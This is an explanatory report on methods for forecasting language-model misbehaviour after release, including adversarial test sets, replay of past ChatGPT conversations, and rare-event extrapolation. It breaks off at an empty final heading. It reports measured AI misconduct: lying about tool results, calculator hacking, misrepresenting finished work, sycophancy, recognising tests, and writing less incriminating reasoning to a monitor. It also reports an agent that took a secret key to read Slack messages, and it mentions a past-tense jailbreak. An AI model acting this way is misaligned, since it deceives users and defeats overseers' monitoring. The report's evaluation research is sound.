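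A developer that wants to know how common harm will be needs a rate as well as a direction. Williams and colleagues tried to derive one from the scores. For each category, they took the three earlier models and fitted a straight line to the logarithms of their test scores and actual rates:

$$\log(\text{rate in use}) = \alpha \log(\text{test failure rate}) + \beta.$$

They then entered GPT-5.4's score to get forecasts. The table compares these forecasts with GPT-5.2's rates, which a developer would already know, and with GPT-5.4's actual rates. All figures are per 100,000 responses.

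| Category | Forecast from test scores | GPT-5.2's actual rate | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 53.9 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 47.6 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 18.6 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 23.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Violence | 12.1 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 6.6 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.7 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.1 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
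| Self-harm | 4.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

Seven of the nine forecasts were within a factor of about 2.1. The forecast for non-violent wrongdoing, such as help with fraud, was too low by a factor of 16, and the one for extremism was too low by even more. In both categories, GPT-5.4 had no failures on the test.

Zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added half a failure to each count, which turned GPT-5.4's score of zero for non-violent wrongdoing into a small positive number. That number was far below the earlier models' 7.7% to 16.3%, so the line gave a correspondingly tiny forecast. The published figures imply a slope, $\alpha$, of about 0.8. At that slope, one failed prompt would have raised GPT-5.4's adjusted count from 0.5 to 1.5 and made the forecast about 2.4 times as high, so the forecast is too sensitive to a single response to be much use.

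Three models are also very few points for fitting a line. For violent wrongdoing, scores and rates had moved in opposite directions, so the published figures give a slope of about −0.6. A worse score therefore lowered the formula's forecast of harm in use.

The nine forecasts had a median error of 1.9×. Assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue unchanged would have given a median error of about 1.4×, so the test scores made the forecasts worse overall than using no test, at least with this method of conversion. The trial was not strictly blind, because Williams and colleagues corrected a mistake in the fit after seeing the actual rates, but the correction improved the test-based forecasts.

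### Old failures and narrow coverage

Testing a new model on prompts that an earlier model failed shows whether the developer has fixed those failures, but it is much less likely to reveal new ones. Suppose the old model fails on 100 of 10,000 common kinds of request, and those 100 become the test. The new model handles 80 of them correctly but fails on 150 kinds that the old model handled well. The failure rate on the test falls from 100% to 20%, even though the new model fails on 170 kinds of request, up from 100.

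The opposite can also happen, which may explain the result for violent wrongdoing. A model can do worse on a few difficult prompts and better on the ordinary requests that make up most traffic. Chance may also have contributed. If the test had 300 prompts, scores of 1.8% and 4.1% would mean about 5 and 12 failures, a difference that could arise without any real change in the model.

Choosing prompts this way also makes comparisons unfair to older models. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used attacker programs to write jailbreaks against its past models, then gave the same prompts to the old and new ones. The company acknowledges that it expected the older models to score lower. To check whether Astra could also resist attacks unlike those it had seen in training, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it hadn't used for training.

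A fixed set of prompts also can't reflect changes in what people ask. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next. Some of that variation may come from OpenAI's adjustments to the product after release, which a pre-release test would also miss.

Adversarial tests also often have gaps in coverage. The Challenging Prompts covered only 9 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues tracked. They tested for prohibited content but not for deceptions such as calculator hacking. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 tested known risks with predetermined triggers, while only two looked for entirely unforeseen ones. Even a test for a known risk can miss variations of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research showing that putting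 a harmful request in the past tense can get around safety training.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave differently if it recognizes a test. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read transcripts of its own work and classify each as real use or a test. For each group of traditional tests, it classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4% for real traffic. It seemed to rely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to produce a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it misclassified as tests often involved schoolwork or users trying out the model's abilities.

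These figures come from tests of coding, mathematics, scheming (pursuing hidden aims) and cheating on tasks, not from the Challenging Prompts. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says that the company's tests built from real traffic don't suffer from this problem. Recognition is therefore unlikely to explain the poor result of 7 out of 13, but it could distort many other adversarial tests.

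In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found weaker but still substantial recognition of tests among 12 models from several companies. They showed each model transcripts from 13 benchmarks and from public collections of real use, and asked it up to five questions about where each transcript came from. Given one test and one real conversation, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time. Within each company's line of commercial models, the newest was always the best at this.

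Recognising a test when asked is different from noticing one unprompted. GPT-5.2 mentioned in its written reasoning that someone might be testing its alignment in 26.8% of the scheming tests, but only 1.2% of the cheating tests and 0.018% of cases in real traffic. A model might also notice a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

A model that notices a test doesn't necessarily behave differently, either. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five showed a gap of more than 1% in compliance between settings, and another in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema discusses newer evidence that suggests otherwise. Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Claude Mythos 5.2 model during an audit and linked awareness of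 a test to a specific choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 32% for the earlier Opus 5. But cheema notes that Anthropic reported almost nothing about how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

A model that recognises a test might behave well because it is being watched, or badly because nothing in a simulation has real consequences. The test would underestimate harm in use in the first case and overestimate it in the second. A forecaster who knows only that the model recognised the test can't correct for the error, because its direction is unknown.

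### GPT-4o's sycophancy

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

The tests OpenAI ran on its own computers generally gave good results, and the small number of real users who tried the GPT‑4o update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released the update anyway because users had responded well. It completed the release on 25 April, changed the model's instructions two days later to reduce the sycophancy, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according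 to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The trial involved real people with their own requests, so unrealistic prompts can't explain this failure. OpenAI had no pre-release test that tracked sycophancy. The trial measured whether users liked the responses, and flattery can raise that measure. The update also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, which OpenAI thinks may have helped cause the problem. Ratings of Claude show a similar weakness, because users gave above-average ratings to conversations that could disempower them.

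OpenAI's tests that could block a release mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide, but sycophancy could harm someone who had asked for nothing harmful. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy to its pre-release tests and to let such problems block a launch.

### The case for adversarial tests

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on the company's Challenging Prompts "are not representative of average production traffic", and the GPT-6 Astra card gives the same warning. OpenAI also runs these tests without the additional safeguards its products have. The GPT-5.6 card separately reports estimates of actual rates, based on replayed conversations.

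Even so, OpenAI wrote in June that it uses the Challenging Prompts for launch decisions. Whether that is sensible depends on the decision, because a drop in the score is good evidence that a new model handles known difficult cases better but, given the record from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, weak evidence that users will receive less prohibited content.

The main argument for adversarial tests is that they can find severe failures that rarely occur in typical traffic. OpenAI doesn't expect its replay method to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a service handled a billion messages a day, a failure that occurred once in a million messages would happen 1,000 times a day. Even one failure could matter if it helped someone build a weapon. Testers can look for such failures directly instead of waiting for them to turn up in a sample.

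Kaur argues that a single harmful output, if testers can reproduce it, shows that the model is capable of producing it, whereas a long series of refusals doesn't rule out that another method would work. This makes adversarial testing more useful for deciding what to fix than for estimating how often harm will occur.

Fixing what testers find also changes the rate of harm after release. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. When someone reports a jailbreak, the company reproduces it, tries to block it and tests again. If the developer repairs a serious weakness found in testing before release, the resulting harm may never appear in the logs. Comparing test scores with later rates of harm would then make the test look like a bad forecast, even though it had helped prevent the harm.

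## Replaying past conversations: OpenAI's deployment simulation

A developer that already has a model in use can take a random sample of what people typed to it and see how a new model answers, instead of writing test prompts or collecting difficult ones. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues tried it on successive ChatGPT models and published the forecasts next to the rates OpenAI later measured. The method was good at predicting the direction of large changes in misbehaviour, but on average the rates it forecast were no more accurate than assuming no change.

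### The five steps

Suppose OpenAI is about to replace GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4. It first draws user messages at random from recent conversations with GPT-5.2. For each one, it discards everything in the conversation after that message. For example, a user might ask for a recipe, receive one and then ask how many calories it contains. If OpenAI draws the calorie question, it keeps all three messages but discards GPT-5.2's answer to that question.

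In the second step, GPT-5.4 writes the next reply. In the third, an automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI wasn't yet tracking. In the fourth, OpenAI adds any important new kinds to its list, finalises the instructions for a grader model and has it label every new reply. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast rate for that kind of misbehaviour. After release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real conversations with GPT-5.4 and compares the results with the forecasts.

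In the paper's notation, $r(X \to Y)$ is the rate of misbehaviour when model $X$ answers conversations from model $Y$'s users, and $r(X)$ is $X$'s actual rate after release. The forecast for GPT-5.4 is therefore $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$, and the outcome is $r(5.4)$. Each simulation covers a single reply. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates.

### The conversations and the categories

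The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four are "Thinking" models, which reason in writing before they answer.

As in the comparison with the Challenging Prompts, the sample leaves out Temporary Chats, business software and people who don't share their data with OpenAI. It also leaves out OpenAI employees, Codex (the company's programming tool) and, for technical reasons, conversations with attached files. The sample therefore excludes a scammer who uploads a list of targets, or one who sends thousands of requests through a program.

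For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are kinds of prohibited content, such as harassment or encouraging a user's emotional dependence. The other nine concern the model's conduct, such as inventing the results of a web search or claiming to be working in the background. These are all harmful-output rates, because the graders label only the model's last reply. The study doesn't measure how often users ask for something harmful.

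### Predicting the direction of change

The researchers compare the simulated rates of the old and new models to predict whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more common. For hate, the simulated rate rose from 12.2 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5 to 20.2 with GPT-5.1. The actual rate rose from 11.4 to 38.0, so the simulation got the direction right but underestimated the increase.

In 13 of the 27 comparisons used to test the Challenging Prompts, the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes. The exception was sexual content in GPT-5.2, where the simulation forecast a fall of about a third but the actual rate rose by two thirds. Across all the categories the study tracked, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of about 84% of changes this large.

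In the other 14 comparisons, where the actual change was smaller, the simulation was right 8 times and the Challenging Prompts were right 9 times. Coin tosses would be right about 7 times. Mistakes about small changes matter less, but before release a developer doesn't know which changes will be large, because it has only the simulation's forecast of their size.

By our count from the published rates, the simulation forecast a change of at least 1.5× in 12 of the 27 comparisons and got the direction right in 10. Both mistakes involved GPT-5.2. The simulation forecast that help with violent crime would fall by more than half, but it rose by about a quarter. It also forecast that graphic violence would fall by 44%, but the rate hardly changed. When the forecast change was below 1.5×, the direction was right in 10 of 15 cases. A large forecast increase is therefore a good reason to investigate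 before release, but a small one is only weak evidence that the rate will rise.

### Predicting the rate

OpenAI reports that its forecasts for these releases had a median multiplicative error of 1.5×, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. Across 60 category-release pairs, the logarithms of the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91.

That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 both misrepresented whether they had completed a task at least 50 times as often as they gave unsafe answers about self-harm. Any forecast that ranked the categories correctly from most to least common would have a high correlation. Across GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes GPT-5.2's rates would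 continue.

The table shows both forecasts for the 11 categories that have no Challenging Prompts test. Rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Simulation's forecast | GPT-5.2's actual rate | GPT-5.4's actual rate | Error of the simulation | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating facts it has indicated are untrue | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 281.2 | 256.0 | 259.1 | 1.1× | 1.0× |
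| Concealing uncertainty | 339.0 | 244.0 | 246.8 | 1.4× | 1.0× |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 | 1.0× | 3.2× |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 15.4 | 49.0 | 34.5 | 2.2× | 1.4× |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 10.6 | 12.6 | 32.1 | 3.0× | 2.5× |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 22.6 | 45.0 | 17.6 | 1.3× | 2.6× |
| Claiming to work in the background | 12.1 | 16.0 | 8.3 | 1.5× | 1.9× |
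| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.1 | 3.5 | 5.2 | 1.7× | 1.5× |
| Remarking that it is in a test | 2.7 | 10.3 | 2.2 | 1.2× | 4.7× |

The simulation's greatest success was in forecasting how often the model would lie about tools, which means misstating or inventing their results. It predicted the threefold increase almost exactly. Over all 20 categories, the simulation and the assumption of no change both had a median error of about 1.5×. The simulation was within a factor of two in 15 categories, compared with 13 for assuming no change, but its worst error was 21×, compared with about 5×.

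The researchers' formal comparison used another measure, the negative log-likelihood. If the grader flags $K$ of $N$ replies and the forecast rate was $p$, the loss is

$$-\bigl(K \log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\bigr),$$

which is lower when the forecast made the observed count more likely. The simulation had a lower loss than the no-change forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher. The statistical test gave p = 0.66, so if the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur about two times in three.

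This measure gives most weight to common misbehaviour. The simulation did worse than the no-change forecast on untrue facts (the first row of the table) and better on extremism, but the first result counted about 73 times as much as the second. If untrue facts were left out, the simulation would be ahead overall, and OpenAI has since written that its grader for this category has relatively low precision. If lying about tools were left out instead, the simulation would be much further behind. Because the overall result depends so heavily on two or three categories, the test can't establish which method is better in general.

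The simulation beat the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where the actual rate had changed by at least 1.5×, but in only 3 of the 9 where the rate had changed less. This difference is partly due to how the categories were split, because a no-change forecast is least accurate where rates change most. The simulation seems to contain real information about large changes, but it also adds errors of its own, which outweigh that information when the rate has changed little.

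The simulation did worse at forecasting the total amount of prohibited content. GPT-5.2's rates for the 11 prohibited categories add up to about 242 per 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast that this total would fall 8% to 222 for GPT-5.4, but it rose 29% to 312. Some replies may belong to more than one category, so these sums could count them twice. The forecasts were too low in 8 of the 11 categories, so their errors added up instead of cancelling out.

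### What the researchers fixed in advance

A forecast is more convincing if the forecasters commit to it before they know the outcome. Williams and colleagues publicly registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release, along with the categories, measurement period and statistical tests. After the release they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before they first looked at the outcomes.

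They then found two mistakes. One was the mistake in the Challenging Prompts fit, and correcting it made that baseline stronger. The other was that they had miscopied GPT-5.2's rate for untrue facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look much worse than it was.

| Version of the forecasts | Simulation against no change | Simulation against Challenging Prompts |
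|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | Better in 11 of 20 categories, p = 0.64 | Better in 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but before seeing outcomes | Better in 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | Better in 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| Final, corrected after seeing outcomes | Better in 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | Better in 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

Only the March forecasts were available when OpenAI released the model, and they didn't beat either baseline by a statistically significant margin. The final version does beat the Challenging Prompts baseline at the usual significance threshold of 0.05, but the researchers say this shouldn't count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. Correcting the copied number accounts for almost all of the change between the last two versions of the comparison with the no-change baseline, and it turned the simulation's small average lead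 into a small deficit.

Nothing here suggests that the researchers picked favorable results, since they published all three versions even though both corrections made the simulation look worse. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are weaker evidence in this respect because the researchers made them after those models had been in use for months.

### The calculator hacking error

The simulation's worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model does sums and passes them off as web searches. GPT-5.2 did this 11.0 times per 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast a rate of 1.7 for GPT-5.4, so a developer relying on it would have thought the problem had almost disappeared. The actual rate was 35.2, which is about 246 cases in a sample of 700,000 replies, compared with the 12 forecast.

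Chance can't explain a gap this large. If the researchers had replayed 200,000 conversations, a true rate of 35.2 per 100,000 would have produced about 70 cases, but the forecast of 1.7 corresponds to only 3 or 4.

Two other explanations are possible. The simulation might not have reproduced the conditions under which ChatGPT runs, or GPT-5.4's users might have asked for different things from GPT-5.2's users. To separate these, the researchers ran a further simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 answered conversations from its own users. The ratio of forecast to outcome then splits into two factors:

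$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}.$$

The first factor measures the effect of a shift in use, because the model and the simulation stay the same and only the source of the conversations changes. The second measures how realistic the simulation is, because the conversations come from the same model's users and only the simulation differs from reality.

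Williams and colleagues found that with a perfectly realistic simulation, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5×. The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of about 21, so the unrealistic simulation must account for a factor of at least 8. Most of the other large errors also came largely from the unrealistic simulation. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT's users, a problem they say they have since fixed. Calculator hacking would be especially sensitive to such differences because it depends on how the model uses its browser.

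The two kinds of error can also cancel out. If an unrealistic simulation halves the estimated rate of some misbehaviour and the older conversations double it, the forecast will be right, and the developer will have no reason to suspect either problem.

The first factor can also reflect differences between the models, not only changes in users. Every conversation of more than one turn contains the old model's earlier replies, and the new model might have answered differently. For example, if GPT-5.2 refused a request and the user rephrased it, the simulation has GPT-5.4 respond to the rephrased request even if it would have fulfilled the original.

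A developer can measure how realistic its simulation is before release by replaying the old model's conversations to the old model itself and comparing the result with that model's known rates. If the simulation finds only half as much harassment as really occurred, the developer might double its forecast for the new model too. Across the nine prohibited categories with published figures, this correction would have reduced the median error for GPT-5.4 from about 1.5× to 1.25×, and for GPT-5.2 from 1.9× to 1.7×. For GPT-5.1, it would have raised the median error slightly, from 1.4× to 1.5×. The correction also assumes that the simulation distorts both models' behaviour equally, which is doubtful when the new model uses its tools differently.

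The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour handled calculator hacking better than the rate forecast did. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that auditing simulated conversations would have revealed it before that release. This was a single success, in hindsight, with a fairly common behaviour. The researchers found no other new kind of misbehaviour when they audited real conversations with GPT-5.4.

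### Past use as a given

Unlike adversarial testing, replaying conversations doesn't require a separate estimate of how many people will attempt misuse, because a random sample already contains harmful and harmless requests in their past proportions. It also catches harmful replies to harmless requests. Much of what the study tracked was behavior of this kind that few users would want, such as a model lying about its search results.

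The simulation forecasts how a new model will respond to a given set of requests, but it assumes that the mix of requests won't change. Suppose 0.5% of the old model's requests were harmful, the new model complies with 2% of harmful requests, and harmless requests never draw harmful replies. The simulation will then forecast 10 harmful replies per 100,000 requests. If a new feature raises the share of harmful requests to 1%, the actual figure will be 20, and the forecast will be wrong by a factor of two even though the simulation reproduced the model's behaviour perfectly.

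The GPT-5 releases were a mild test of this weakness, because each model replaced a similar one in the same product after a few months and presumably kept most of its users. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the method can handle sudden changes in what a model can do. For example, before Grok could edit photographs on X, few users would have asked it to undress the people in them, so replaying conversations from that time would have given little warning of the requests that came in the weeks after the change.

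The age of the conversations may matter even between similar models. The GPT-5.2 conversations dated from 11 December to 31 January and the outcomes for GPT-5.4 from 12 to 26 March, a gap of about six weeks. The researchers chose a long period for the conversations to cover more kinds of use and even out seasonal habits. They later concluded that the most recent conversations might have been better, because rates of misbehaviour often drifted while a single model was in use.

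A developer that expects its users to change could reweight the sample. Suppose a simulated model misbehaves in 200 of every 100,000 replies about relationships and 20 of every 100,000 replies about everything else. If relationships make up 10% of traffic, the overall rate is 38 per 100,000. If the developer expects that share to reach 20% after release, it can forecast a rate of 56 per 100,000. Reweighting still requires a forecast of demand from another source, and it can't help with requests that nobody has made yet.

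### A version for outsiders

Only OpenAI can sample ChatGPT's private conversations, so the researchers also tested whether outsiders could use WildChat instead, a public collection of chatbot conversations. People contributed these conversations in 2023 and 2024 in return for free use of older OpenAI models. The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each answer 100,000 of them, then compared the results with each model's actual rates in ChatGPT.

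Predictions from WildChat had an average multiplicative error of 2.44×, compared with 1.75× for predictions from OpenAI's own recent conversations. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time, a little better than chance. Outsiders also can't see the model's private reasoning, which companies don't publish and the misconduct graders normally read. Without the reasoning, the average error for the misconduct categories rose from 2.5× to 3.1×, although the difference was not statistically significant.

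The errors are smaller than one might expect from conversations two to three years old. For ordinary chat, the model may affect these rates more than the exact mix of requests does. A forecast with an error of 2.44× is also more useful to an outsider than to OpenAI, because OpenAI can forecast more accurately from the previous model's rates, which an outsider usually can't look up.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and found a wider spread of errors. About 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the actual rate. The errors were much larger for six kinds of misconduct that mostly occur when a model uses tools or works through long tasks. WildChat contains little of either. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

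Williams and colleagues also had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and asked GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply showed any misaligned behaviour. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes scenarios, the two methods ranked the models almost identically. That agreement doesn't show that WildChat predicts how often those models misbehave in use, because the researchers had no usage data from the other companies to check against. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. They encourage other laboratories to measure how well public conversations predict their own models' behaviour.

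### Simulating the tools of a coding agent

Replaying a conversation is harder if the model also uses tools. A coding agent may read files, run programs and contact other computers hundreds of times during one task, and those files and computers will have changed since the original conversation. OpenAI also can't simply give an unreleased model access to real systems, because it might do the damage the test was meant to predict.

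The researchers solved this by having a second language model simulate the tools. When the agent tried to open a file or run a command, the second model wrote what the computer would have returned. To make its answers realistic, the researchers gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to some online services.

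The researchers tested this on about 120,000 Codex tasks from OpenAI's own employees. A judge, GPT-5.4, saw the real and simulated versions of the same task and had to pick the real one. It mistook the simulation for the real version 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, which is about the same as guessing. When the researchers had GPT-5.4 redo its own past tasks, its simulated rates of misconduct were also close to its real ones.

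The 49.5% may make the simulation look somewhat better than it is. GPT-5.4 both simulated the tools and served as the judge, and the researchers had revised the instructions for both roles over eight rounds. A judge can also miss a difference that affects how the agent behaves. The original conversation helps least when the new model acts differently from the old one, and new kinds of misconduct may well begin that way.

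### Forecasts in system cards

OpenAI has included estimates from replayed conversations in its safety reports since GPT-5.4. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April, forecast that about 56 of every 100,000 GPT-5.5 replies would break the company's harassment rules. OpenAI called the method "experimental" and acknowledged significant biases in some estimates. The forecast covers only the model itself. ChatGPT has further safeguards that block some replies, so OpenAI expected users to see fewer violations.

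In July, OpenAI forecast a harassment rate of 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its next family. This is 85% lower than the rate in GPT-5.5's card, but most of the gap must come from changes in how OpenAI measures harassment, because it found no significant difference in harassment when it simulated both models with the same software. OpenAI said these changes also prevented it from fairly comparing its GPT-5.5 forecasts with the model's actual behavior after release, and promised to prioritize making such comparisons possible.

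The GPT-5.6 card handles uncertainty better than the earlier one. It compares the old and new models within the same simulation and reports how closely the simulation reproduced GPT-5.5's known behaviour. The median error was 1.2× for prohibited content and 1.5× for misconduct. These figures measure only how realistic the simulation is, not any error from changes in how people use the model, so the forecasts will probably be less accurate.

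OpenAI forecast two statistically significant changes in prohibited content. Sexual content would rise by 40%, to 0.07% of replies, and harmful responses about mental health would fall by roughly 40%, to 0.02%. OpenAI used a lenient threshold for significance, p < 0.1, and didn't adjust for the number of categories it tested. With ten categories, this threshold would produce one false alarm on average even if nothing had changed.

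The July card comes closer to a successful check of the simulation for coding agents. The simulation indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI then saw increases of similar size when it monitored its employees' real use of the model. It gave no figures for the comparison, and its employees are a far narrower group than its customers.

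The forecast for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, also concerns internal coding work. OpenAI had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol redo the last turn of 54,218 Codex tasks. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's attempts for actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, compared with 73 of Sol's. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

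The difference between 34 and 73 is unlikely to be due to chance, but two other findings in the card make it harder to interpret. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being in a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. One of the method's main attractions had been that models could hardly tell it from real use. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags, so the awareness Astra expressed doesn't explain the difference.

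The other difficulty is that the monitor relies on the model's written reasoning to judge its actions. OpenAI reports in the same card that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write incriminating things in its reasoning, so some of the fall in flags could reflect misconduct that the monitor no longer detects. Checking the forecast against Astra's real use wouldn't reveal this, because the same monitor would miss the same kinds of cases there and the forecast would appear accurate.

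## Estimating harms too rare to appear in a test

Replaying conversations can only measure failures that occur in the replays. Researchers have tried to estimate rarer failures by measuring how close a model comes to failing, or by making it fail more often and correcting for that afterwards.

### What an empty sample rules out

If a failure occurs in a fraction $\pi$ of conversations, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent conversations is $(1-\pi)^n$. When a test shows no failures, the usual 95% upper limit on $\pi$ is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a paper on planning small clinical trials, gives the exact solution, $\pi = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, which is nearly $3/n$ for large samples.

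By this rule, 200,000 conversations without a failure are compatible with a rate of up to 1.5 per 100,000. At a billion conversations a day, that would be 15,000 failures daily. The rule also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only half, the upper limit doubles to $6/n$.

Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. The chance that it appears at least once in a simulation of one million conversations is $1-(1-10^{-7})^{1{,}000{,}000}$, or about 9.5%. OpenAI would have to replay about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it. If the failure appeared once in the smaller simulation, the estimated rate would be one in a million, which is ten times too high.

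### OpenAI's threshold for unknown failures

A new kind of failure is harder to find than a known one, because the auditors have to recognise it before they can count it. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues worked out how common a new kind of misbehaviour would have to be for their audit to be almost certain to find it. They assumed that the audit would recognise any kind that appeared at least ten times in the sample, and that there were at most ten new kinds. They accepted a 5% chance of missing any of them, which allows a 0.5% chance for each kind. The threshold is the smallest rate $\theta$ that satisfies

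$$\Pr[\text{Binomial}(N,\theta) < 10] \le 0.005.$$

A failure has to occur about 20 times on average for the chance of fewer than ten occurrences to be this small. The sample had about 700,000 conversations, so the threshold is 20 in 700,000, or 2.86 per 100,000. That is nearly seven times the $3/n$ limit for the same sample, mainly because the audit requires ten occurrences instead of one.

Failures below the threshold can still be detected, but detection is less likely. A new kind of failure with a rate of 1 per 100,000 would appear seven times on average and have about a 17% chance of appearing ten times or more.

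The weakest assumption in this calculation is that ten examples are always enough for the audit to recognise a new problem. The evidence for the audit's sensitivity is that it found calculator hacking, which was far more common. The calculation also uses 700,000 real conversations from after the release. Under the same rules, simulating 200,000 conversations before release would give a threshold of about 10 per 100,000.

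### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A language model's output is partly random, so a model may refuse a query 999 times and give a harmful answer on the next attempt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces the harmful behaviour. Elicitation probabilities make a test informative even if the model never fails in it, because they distinguish a query with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a harmful answer from one with a one-in-a-billion chance, even though a single try of either would probably produce a refusal.

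The researchers, most of whom work at Anthropic, first estimate the elicitation probability $p$ of every test query. They convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises as $p$ rises. They then estimate, for each of the ten highest scores, the fraction $S(\psi)$ of queries that would score higher.

The next step relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs such as floods. For many distributions, the logarithm of $S$ is close to a straight line at the highest scores:

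$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b.$$

The researchers fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten points. Among $n$ future queries, the riskiest should have roughly the score that one query in $n$ exceeds. Setting $S$ to $1/n$ and solving gives that score, $Q(n)$, which converts back to a probability:

$$Q(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad p = e^{-e^{-Q(n)}}.$$

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the formula in this form. Jones and colleagues printed it with the sign of $b$ reversed.

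For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-4}$ and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-3}$. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. On a straight line, it shrinks by a quarter again with every tenfold increase in queries, to 2.25 and then to about 1.69. The forecast is therefore that the riskiest of 100,000 queries will have a chance of about $10^{-1.69}$, or 2%, of producing a harmful answer, which is far higher than for any query in the test.

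The straight line is an assumption, since extreme value theory allows two other shapes for the tail. Jones and colleagues justify their choice partly by analogy with how a model's errors shrink as its training grows. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a shorter account of the work, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold it is further down.

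### How accurate the extrapolation was

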